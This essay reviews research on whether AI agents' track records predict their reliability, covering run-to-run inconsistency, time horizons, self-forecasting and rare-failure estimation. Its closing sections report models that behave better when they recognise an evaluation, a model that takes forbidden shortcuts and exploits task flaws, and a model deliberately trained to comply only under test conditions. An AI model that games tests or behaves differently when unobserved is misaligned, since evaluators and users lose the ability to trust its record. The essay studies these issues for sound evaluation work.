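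In one case, two runs of a model at temperature zero began a task with the same 93 tokens. From token 94, one run wrote a plan to search for a particular piece of code, and the other wrote a plan to check the source code in general. The first run then searched a single file, while the second searched a whole directory. The first eventually inserted its change in the wrong place and broke the program, while the second found the right place and passed.

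Repeated runs usually diverged very early. For one agent at its normal temperature, the first difference typically came at the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through. Setting the temperature to zero only delayed this to the 56th token. Longer tasks leave more room for an early difference to affect the result, so a track record on short tasks may be weak evidence of consistency on long ones.

### Steady averages and unsteady tasks

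Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, and ran all 500 tasks ten times in every arrangement, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each arrangement, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation and sometimes increased it. For DeepSWE-preview, it also cut the success rate in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%.

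Their results for two agents show what happened over five attempts:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Devstral-2 solved about 27% of the 500 tasks in some of its five attempts but not in others. Two of its runs therefore disagreed on at least 54 tasks on average. But its best and worst scores were only 16 tasks apart, because the tasks gained from one run to another mostly offset the tasks lost.

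This pattern is at least as old as GPT-4. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an agent based on that model, with scores between 17.3% and 18.7%. Although the scores varied little, the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so it must have failed many tasks in some runs that it solved in others.

The expense assistant's owner could easily misread a steady monthly error rate in the same way. If three claims out of 300 go wrong every month, the assistant might be unable to handle those three, or there might be 30 difficult claims that each have a 10% chance of failing. She would have to run the same claims again to find out.

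Even the average can mislead when someone compares two agents. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs for a good chance (80%) of detecting a true difference. With the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, it is approximately

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of an agent's score between runs and $\delta$ is the true difference. The median $\sigma$ in their experiments was 1.5 points. Detecting an improvement of two points then takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting one point takes 36. A vendor who announces that a new version scores two points higher on a single run has therefore shown very little. These numbers apply only to the same fixed set of tasks.

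Results also varied between repeated runs in earlier kinds of machine learning. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which researchers adapted one language model to its tasks 2,100 times, changing only the random seed, and got substantially different results.

Scores on individual tasks can vary far more between runs than average scores do. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in real business software and gives partial credit. On one task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. On another, an agent scored 0 out of 28 points in one run and 19 in a second, in which it recorded two expenses correctly and created three follow-up tasks. These cases were picked because they were striking, so they show how much two runs can differ but not how often they differ that much.

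### Easy questions, asked again

Models might be more consistent on simple questions than on software problems or airline bookings. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants.

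The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they solved every family of questions when allowed four tries. Their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, under a stricter score that required a model to answer all four variants correctly on every try. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the model that scored 92.4% as GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest strict score among the other models was 18.6%.

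Each family of easy questions had four variants, and the models answered each variant four times, giving 16 answers per family. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The best models did much better than that, so their errors must have been concentrated in a minority of families. In the families they failed, roughly one answer in five was wrong.

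Most of those few involve pictures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Rojas (2026) adds in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of wrong attempts came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. An assistant that reads photographed receipts needs a similar skill to match each amount to the right line. The owner would benefit from starting her repeated tests with crumpled and crowded receipts.

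The questions are easy for people, but they are not a representative sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd. Models presumably do better on the ordinary questions this process excluded. A person would also make occasional mistakes over 16 answers, especially when counting. The exam shows that a gap exists, and where to look for it, more reliably than it shows how often a model will fail in daily use.

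### Would a more capable model make this redundant?

As long as models make mistakes, it matters whether an agent fails on the same recognisable tasks every time or on different ones, so consistency is worth measuring separately from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, and that improving accuracy would eventually make the separate measure unnecessary. But they argue that current models are far from 100% on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests.

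The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because accuracy well below 100% already limits how inconsistent an agent can be. If an agent's average success probability is $a$, its true outcome consistency must be at least $(2a-1)^2$, because the average of squares is never less than the square of the average. That minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, so two equally accurate agents could differ widely in consistency, but it rises to 0.96 at 99% accuracy, which leaves little room for a difference.

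But two assistants can have similar consistency scores even when their errors differ in a way that matters. Assistant A, which errs at random on 1% of claims, has a true consistency of 0.96, and Assistant B, which errs only on one odd receipt layout, has a consistency of 1. Each makes about 100 errors over 10,000 claims, but only B's are easy to prevent.

Whether she can ignore that depends on what an error costs. In *New Paper*, their post about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that unsupervised high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of failures stops mattering. They doubted that language-model agents were on track to reach that level. An owner who loses $250 per error breaks even at 98%, so at 99.5% she could reasonably stop checking even if the errors were random. If she lost $25,000 per error, she would still need to know where the errors were.

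### Is the gap closing?

Across the models they tested, Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The researchers suggest that it is easier for an agent to behave consistently on airline tasks, which have fixed tools and clear rules, than on open-ended web tasks.

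However, the overall score falls if an agent does the same things in a different order or uses more computing power on one run than on another, so it isn't a success rate. The best airline agent in Princeton's table scores 0.88 overall and 0.79 for keeping its actions in the same order. An auditor might care about the order, but the owner of an expense assistant mostly cares whether the right amount reaches the right person. For her purposes, agents may have improved more than the overall score indicates.

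Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that its progress isn't necessarily slow. A linear extension of their trend for an earlier set of 14 models would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect the trend to stay linear, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. That expectation is also a guess, and two years of data can't show whether it or the linear projection is right.

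The gap was still there in results from November 2026. Even the best model in *Humanity's First Exam* was not fully consistent on 7.6% of the families, although it could solve all of them. Milletarì and Kundu report that the strongest models still struggle to perform consistently on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks, and that no model leads in every type of business. These results don't establish a trend, because neither test existed two years ago.

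The evidence is consistent with the gap closing on structured tasks and hardly changing on open-ended ones. On any one test the gap has to close eventually, because an agent that almost always succeeds can't be inconsistent very often. The expense assistant's job is fairly structured, which is encouraging, but it also involves photographs and money, where current models still make many of their mistakes. For a few dollars, its owner could run 100 of her old claims through it five times each, on different days, and count how many it gets right every time.

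## Whether success on one kind of task predicts success on another

Rerunning old claims can show how consistently the assistant handles the kinds of claim it has already processed. Its owner also needs to know how it will perform when new kinds arrive or a rare kind becomes common.

Suppose another company has an assistant that gets 99% of routine claims right but only 60% of foreign-currency claims. If a share $f$ of the claims are foreign, its average success probability is

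$$0.99\,(1-f) + 0.60\,f$$

The assistant's average accuracy is 98% when eight in every 300 claims are foreign. It falls to 80% if half the claims are foreign, even though the assistant is as good as before. On the old mix, this company should expect about six errors in 300 claims, roughly three of them among the eight foreign ones. Anyone who sorted the errors by kind of claim would probably notice the problem, but nobody could detect it from the 98% average alone.

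The owner with 300 clean claims has no errors to sort. If eight of her claims were foreign, an assistant that gets 31% of foreign claims wrong would still have a 5% chance of getting all eight right. For the old mix of claims, her 95% upper bound on the average error rate is 1%. If foreign claims rise to half the total, the bound rises to about 16%, because she can't rule out that the assistant is perfect on routine claims and wrong on 31% of foreign ones. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix, so rerunning the old claims wouldn't help.

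### Borrowing evidence from related tasks

Eight claims seem too few to support much of a conclusion about foreign claims, but the owner may think her other 292 provide some evidence. HIP-LLM, a method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues for such cases, divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and reading, and each domain into subdomains. Results in one subdomain affect estimates for the others in the same domain, but not for other domains.

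Within a domain, the method assumes that the subdomains' success probabilities cluster around an average $\mu$, and a number $\nu$ describes how tightly. For given values of $\mu$ and $\nu$, a subdomain with $C$ successes in $N$ tasks has an estimated success probability of

$$\frac{C + \mu\nu}{N + \nu}$$

In effect, the related tasks add $\nu$ imaginary results with an average of $\mu$. Suppose foreign claims in general succeed 95% of the time, and the assistant has got one of two Hungarian bills right. An estimate based only on those two bills would be 50%. If kinds of foreign claim differ a lot ($\nu = 4$), the estimate is 80%, and if they are very similar ($\nu = 100$), it is 94%. For a kind of claim with 180 successes in 200, the same two values of $\nu$ give 90% and 92%, because the 200 real results outweigh the imaginary ones.

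HIP-LLM also learns about $\mu$ and $\nu$ from the data, starting from a range of priors instead of one. In the paper's example, an assessor thinks the average is between 80% and 90% and gives this belief the weight of 30 to 100 observations. Suppose the owner holds the same belief about foreign claims and has seen eight successes out of eight. If we just try the extreme values of $\mu$ and $\nu$, the chance that the next foreign claim succeeds is between 81% and 92%, and the chance that the next ten all succeed is between 14% and 48%. The ranges are this wide because she started with a range of beliefs, and eight claims are too few to narrow it much.

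To get a figure for the whole system, the method weights each subdomain by its share of actual use, as given by the operational profile. It then works out the chance of $n$ successes in a row for every prior in the range and reports the lowest and highest. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried different weights on two reading tests, one with yes/no questions and one with multiple-choice questions from school exams. The models' accuracy on each test gives these averages:

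| Share of multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

The two models look almost equally good in the top row but very different in the bottom one. GPT-4o's drop comes from its score of 55% on the multiple-choice test. That score may be a mistake, because the table gives 86% to Claude Haiku 3.5, which the same paper elsewhere ranks below GPT-4o on that test. The table is therefore better evidence of how weights affect scores than of how good GPT-4o was.

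Reporting results for a range of priors doesn't protect against using the wrong weights. In a simulation with a true average success probability of 58.6%, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set the weights by dataset size, as someone who knew nothing about actual use might. With a few hundred results per subdomain, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.1% to 57.5%, all below the true value. An owner who is unsure of next year's mix of tasks should include that uncertainty in the calculation too, which the method allows.

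HIP-LLM assumes fresh, independent sessions, so it doesn't suit an assistant that keeps notes between claims. The assessor also has to decide which tasks to group together. If the assessor groups Hungarian bills with German ones, which seems natural, the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether success on one helps predict success on the other.

### How far success carries over

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 31 datasets about subjects such as flight delays, bank marketing and hospital readmissions. The researchers gave four language models one row of a table at a time, with one field hidden, and asked a question with two possible answers about the missing value. In each dataset, they hid the field that people normally want to predict and also about ten others in turn, for a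 total of 316 tasks.

They scored each task by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a case where the answer is yes than to one where it is no. Random guessing scores 0.5. On many datasets, GPT-4o-mini scored above 0.9 for some fields and below 0.5 for others. Only 19% of the variation in its scores was between datasets, and the rest was between fields of the same dataset. Under the simplest statistical model of such data, the scores on nine fields of a dataset would explain only about 13% of the variation in the score on a tenth.

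One objection is that some fields are harder for anyone to predict. A patient's age group may be predictable from the rest of the record, while the day of admission may be close to random. Ren and colleagues therefore divided each score by that of a standard prediction program trained on the right answers. The share of variation between datasets then rose to 53%, so the model was relatively good at some subjects once the difficulty of each task was taken out. But users can't make that adjustment in practice, and a mistake on an expense claim costs just as much if the claim was hard to get right.

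The models were small or are now old, and the tasks differ from expense claims. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, whereas the receipt and the policy normally determine what a claim is worth. So success may well carry over better between kinds of expense claim than between fields of a medical table. More encouragingly, GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model tended to do well on the same tasks, and each model's score explained about half of the variation in the other's. Another company's results on Hungarian bills, even with a different assistant, might therefore be a better guide to how the owner's assistant will handle such bills than its own results on train tickets.

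Current agents are also uneven, and success at work that a computer can check seems to be a poor guide to success at other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI has found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the original test tasks of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's tasks were easier to check but also easier in general, and either or both could explain the gap.

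METR has since tested models on work that depends on judgement. When it asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Even so, models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now score just above METR's bar for such tasks, while models a year ago were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is much easier in coding and mathematics than in choosing a research direction.

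The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test, trying models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The index may still rank models correctly, but a high rank doesn't show that a model is good enough for a particular job.

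### Mistakes on tasks that look easy

People often assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones. For example, they would expect an accountant who can handle the accounts for a merger to be able to add up a hotel bill. If this held for AI systems, the owner could test the assistant on her hardest claims and, if it did well, trust it with the rest.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models are more reliable on questions that people find easier. They compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and asked people how hard the questions were. The models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder, but people could not count on correct answers even at the lowest level of difficulty. Larger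 models trained to follow instructions improved most on hard questions, and they were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where earlier models had avoided the question.

Those models are long out of date, and the best current ones rarely fail on easy text questions. But *Humanity's First Exam* shows that the gap has not closed completely for questions about pictures.

The time a task takes people is another common but rough measure of its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. He estimated that difficulty for the systems generally rose with human time, but hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Within that range, human time is therefore a poor predictor of which of two tasks an AI system is more likely to fail.

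Testing the assistant on a harder mix of claims than it will handle in use therefore works only if the mix is harder for the assistant, not just for people. A long, complicated hotel bill in clear print may be easier for it than a short one photographed at an angle.

### Longer tasks

Suppose each of the 300 claims had two receipts, so the assistant has handled 600 receipts without an error. If errors are independent and equally likely on every receipt, that record bounds the error rate at 0.5% per receipt. An employee then returns from a long trip and submits a claim with 40 receipts. The assistant could make an error on any of them, so up to 18% of such claims could contain an error. A clean record on short claims is therefore weak evidence about long ones, even if the receipts are no harder.

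METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the best-known measure of this effect for software tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, runs an AI agent on it six times, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate as a function of that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

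The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent can work, since agents usually finish much faster than people. It applies to single tasks that nobody could easily split up. In METR's example, solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, 300 claims that each take a person five minutes don't add up to a 25-hour task, and completing them doesn't show that the assistant could manage one.

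*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Horizons have grown quickly since. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives 50% horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

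The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's set (2026) take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, so the other times were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks.

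Even the 80% horizon is far too lenient for an owner who needs a 98% or 99% success rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The owner could instead extrapolate from the 50% horizon, but that requires a theory of how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that in every minute of a task (measured in human time) the agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. This is called a constant hazard. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

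$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This works mathematically like a run of independent claims, with minutes in place of claims. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 81% of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could do tasks of about ten minutes with 99% reliability.

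A constant hazard doesn't fit GPT-5's results very well. It predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the actual figure is 25 minutes. It also fits METR's repeated runs poorly. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of these tasks, only about one task in 30 would have come out the same way in all six runs.

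A mistake doesn't always make a task fail, because an agent that tests its work can go back and fix it. Ord noticed that people in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict, which may be partly because they correct their mistakes.

One way to save the idea is to let each task have its own hazard. Some short tasks then defeat the agent almost every time, and some long ones give it no trouble. Across all tasks, success falls quickly at first and more slowly later, as if the hazard declined with length. A curve of the form $2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$, with $\kappa$ at about two-thirds, matches both of GPT-5's horizons. So does a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which is the kind that METR uses. They disagree about everything else:

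| Curve for GPT-5 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 9% |
| Declining hazard | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 20% |
| Logistic | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 26% |

The two curves that fit better give shorter horizons at very high reliability but predict higher success rates on long tasks. Estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of eight, so none deserves much confidence. They also describe software tasks in general, whereas an agent may be almost perfect at one kind of ten-minute task. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work. The owner would do better to sort her own record by the number of receipts and check whether claims with more receipts go wrong more often.

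### Asking the model whether it will succeed

If an old record provides little evidence about a new kind of task, perhaps the assistant can predict its own success. The owner could then give it the tasks it predicts it will get right and leave the rest to a person.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this in three experiments. In the first, they asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones and seemed better at predicting which tasks they would solve, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

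In the second experiment, a model received nine successive offers of work and could see the results of its earlier attempts. It earned $1 if it accepted a task and solved it, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, which meant that accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of the offers and made money, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. All the models remained overconfident, even after failing about half of the tasks they had seen.

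The models' choices were reasonable given their own estimates, so the problem was that the estimates were inaccurate. Sonnet 3.5 improved mostly by becoming more cautious, and hardly at all by getting better at telling which tasks it could do. The expense assistant's owner could impose the same caution by raising the confidence the assistant needs before it may approve a claim alone.

The third experiment used longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls in each. After every step, the researchers asked the model how likely it was to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, although the researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the model learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and slowly on tasks they went on to fail.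 Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

Barkan and colleagues had to switch off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast. Their newest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old or more. Rabanser and colleagues have since found better calibration in recent models, though they measured the confidence a model reports after doing the task. Overconfidence may therefore be shrinking, but a small amount can still lose the owner money. If each error costs $250, she breaks even on skipping a check when the assistant is right 98% of the time. If it reports 99% confidence on claims it gets right 95% of the time, each skipped check saves her $5 and costs her $12.50 on average.

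She could try to correct for this by treating every reported 99% as 95%. But she would have to learn the correction from claims with known answers, and it might not hold for a new kind of claim. Ren and colleagues found that a model's probabilities were often too high throughout one task and too low throughout another, so a correction that worked for the first task would make the probabilities for the second less accurate.

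### Other signs of success

Ren and colleagues also looked for ways to predict a model's performance without knowing the right answers. Asking a model to rate its own skill from a description of the task helped somewhat with GPT-4o but hardly at all with the smaller models. The spread of the model's predictions was a better indicator. A model that gave nearly the same probability to every row of a table usually couldn't tell the cases apart. This spread explained about 60% of the variation in performance between datasets for GPT-4o. It explained 27% for the small Llama model, which was still more than any other indicator they tried.

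GPT-4o-mini had an average AUC of 0.72 across all tasks, but 0.84 on those where its predictions were most spread out. Ren and colleagues then trained a separate program to predict a model's score from the full pattern of its predictions, and tested the program on unseen datasets. Its forecasts were clearly better than guessing but had large errors on some tasks. The patterns that predicted scores differed between models, so such a program would need retraining whenever its owner changed models.

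The same sign would be harder to interpret for expense claims. If the assistant approves all of the first 20 Hungarian bills with the same high confidence, it may be unable to read them, or the Budapest staff may be honest. She could find out by slipping in a few bills that break the policy. Barkan and colleagues mention that researchers can instead estimate a model's confidence from the activity inside its network, but an owner who reaches the model through a provider's endpoint normally can't see that activity.

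Ren and colleagues recommend using their signs to decide which tasks look promising, but advise checking against correct answers before anything important depends on the result. The owner could ask the Budapest office for 30 old bills and have a reviewer check the assistant's work on them. At $5 a bill, this would cost $150. If all 30 were right, the upper bound on the error rate for such bills would be about 10%.

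## Rare failures and records made under test conditions

Thirty bills, or even 300 claims, can only reveal errors that happen fairly often. Suppose that once in 100,000 claims, the expense assistant does something much worse than misreading a receipt, such as paying out a whole department's travel budget. The chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 trials is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{1000} \approx 1\%$$

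In a million uses, the expected number of such payments is ten, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. The owner would need about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

At 300 claims a month, she has about a 30% chance of encountering this failure in ten years. A vendor with 1,000 customers like her should expect three such failures every month, yet nearly all of those customers would have a perfect record for the month. For failures this rare, she would learn more from the vendor's count of incidents across all its customers than from her own record, provided the other customers notice and report them.

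### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures in deployment from a much smaller test. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would respond with the failure, called the query's elicitation probability. Sampling many outputs for the same query gives an estimate. If the failure is one exact wording, its probability can be calculated from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less computation.

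Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log\bigl(-\log Q(n)\bigr) \approx c + d\,\log n$$

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest values in their test and extend it to the size of the deployment. Suppose the riskiest claim in 100 has a 0.01% chance of a disastrous payment, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. These are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrank by a quarter. If each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another quarter, the riskiest claim in 10,000 has a 0.6% chance and the riskiest in 100,000 has a 2% chance.

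The researchers tested this on Claude models from 2024, using 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without this method, a test with no failures would have given only an upper bound.

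Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence. The forecasts were still fairly accurate in a smaller experiment where Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers. They also found that the combined risk over many queries can be high even when no single query is likely to fail, because the small chances add up.

The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, and Jones and colleagues checked its forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. It also requires someone to define the bad behaviour in advance. The line can be extended only if the tail is smooth. Assistant B, which fails only on one odd receipt layout, might have almost no chance of error on other claims but a 100% chance on any claim with that layout. If the sample doesn't include that layout, the ten highest values won't reflect the risk.

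*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure the risk of a single query with fewer samples. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful outputs more common, samples from the altered model, and then corrects for how much less likely the original model was to produce each output. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 outputs would have a 5% chance of including at least one such failure. But any estimate depends on the queries used. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which measured how often 12 models use extreme amounts of computing power, reports that the probabilities varied substantially with the choice of prompts.

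### Can models tell tests from real use?

If a model behaves differently in tests, its past test results are not exchangeable with its future results in use, however many tests there were. There is some evidence that models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. The results reached an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work (guessing would score 0.5).

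Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models, fresh transcripts and questions chosen to suit each model. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. These scores are hard to compare with the 2025 ones because the transcripts differ. They also depend partly on writing style, since every model tended to classify conversations written by Claude as real use.

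The gap can be much wider for standard tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

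A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and may not act differently if it does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that mentioning being in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5, although the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. However, OpenAI writes that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

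A small experiment from November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), suggests that the effect may be growing. peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rates fell to 53% and 7%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line was also far more explicit than the cues in most tests. But Fable 5.2 had cheated in only about 10% of runs on a set of similar tests, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, and it exploited flaws in a programming task that was not built as a trap. It may therefore have scored low on those tests partly because it recognised the traps.

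Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 provides similar evidence. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that investigators linked internal signs of test recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a test, rather than better, because nothing it does there has real consequences.

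The owner's 300 claims came from real employees, so her record is better in this respect than a benchmark score. But suppose the assistant's instructions include the sentence "A reviewer will check every decision." If she deletes it on the day she stops checking, she changes the assistant's input on every later claim, and a single sentence can evidently affect its decisions. It would be safer to delete the sentence first and keep checking for another few hundred claims.

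### Behaviour that depends on unseen conditions

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers a system that behaves exactly like a safe one except when some trigger is present. The trigger appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of tests and a larger share $\delta$ of real use. The chance that none of $m$ random tests contains the trigger is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$.

Suppose the trigger is present in one test in 10,000 but in one real claim in ten, and the assistant gets every such claim wrong. A run of 1,000 tests then has a 90% chance of never including the trigger. If the owner initially thought her assistant was equally likely to be this one or a perfect one, 1,000 tests without an error would lower her probability that it is the faulty one only from 50% to 47.5%.

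Srivastava proves that no way of analysing the tests can get around this. Whatever method an evaluator uses to estimate the average loss in real use, there is some system for which the expected error is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

where $L$ is the extra loss when the trigger is present. With the numbers above and $L=1$, that is 2.3 percentage points. About 30,000 tests would give a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. If the trigger never appears in tests, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound stays the same for every $m$. No length of record can then exclude the bad behaviour.

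A trigger doesn't have to involve anything like deception. In one of Srivastava's examples, a car that was rarely tested in snow goes to a driver who lives in a snowy region. For the expense assistant, the trigger could be a trip over New Year. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, observes that an evaluator can't tell from test results whether a system's behaviour depends on test conditions by accident or because the system pursues different aims in different settings. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to comply perfectly when the prompt clearly signalled a test, and less reliably when the signal was only implicit. This shows that such a model is possible and easy to make, but not how often one arises by itself.

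The argument is valid, but it applies to everything with a track record. A cashier with 20 honest years might steal on the first day the cameras fail, and no number of days with working cameras can rule that out. Employers rely on cashiers anyway, because they have other reasons to think that most honest cashiers would stay honest without cameras. For an AI system, the argument's weight depends on how plausible the particular trigger is. New Year trips could plausibly trigger failures in the expense assistant because the travel allowances change. The evidence on test recognition makes it plausible that recent models behave differently when a situation looks like a test. A trigger that nobody has reason to suspect deserves less weight, although reasons to suspect one have to come from outside the track record.

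### Making the record more like real use

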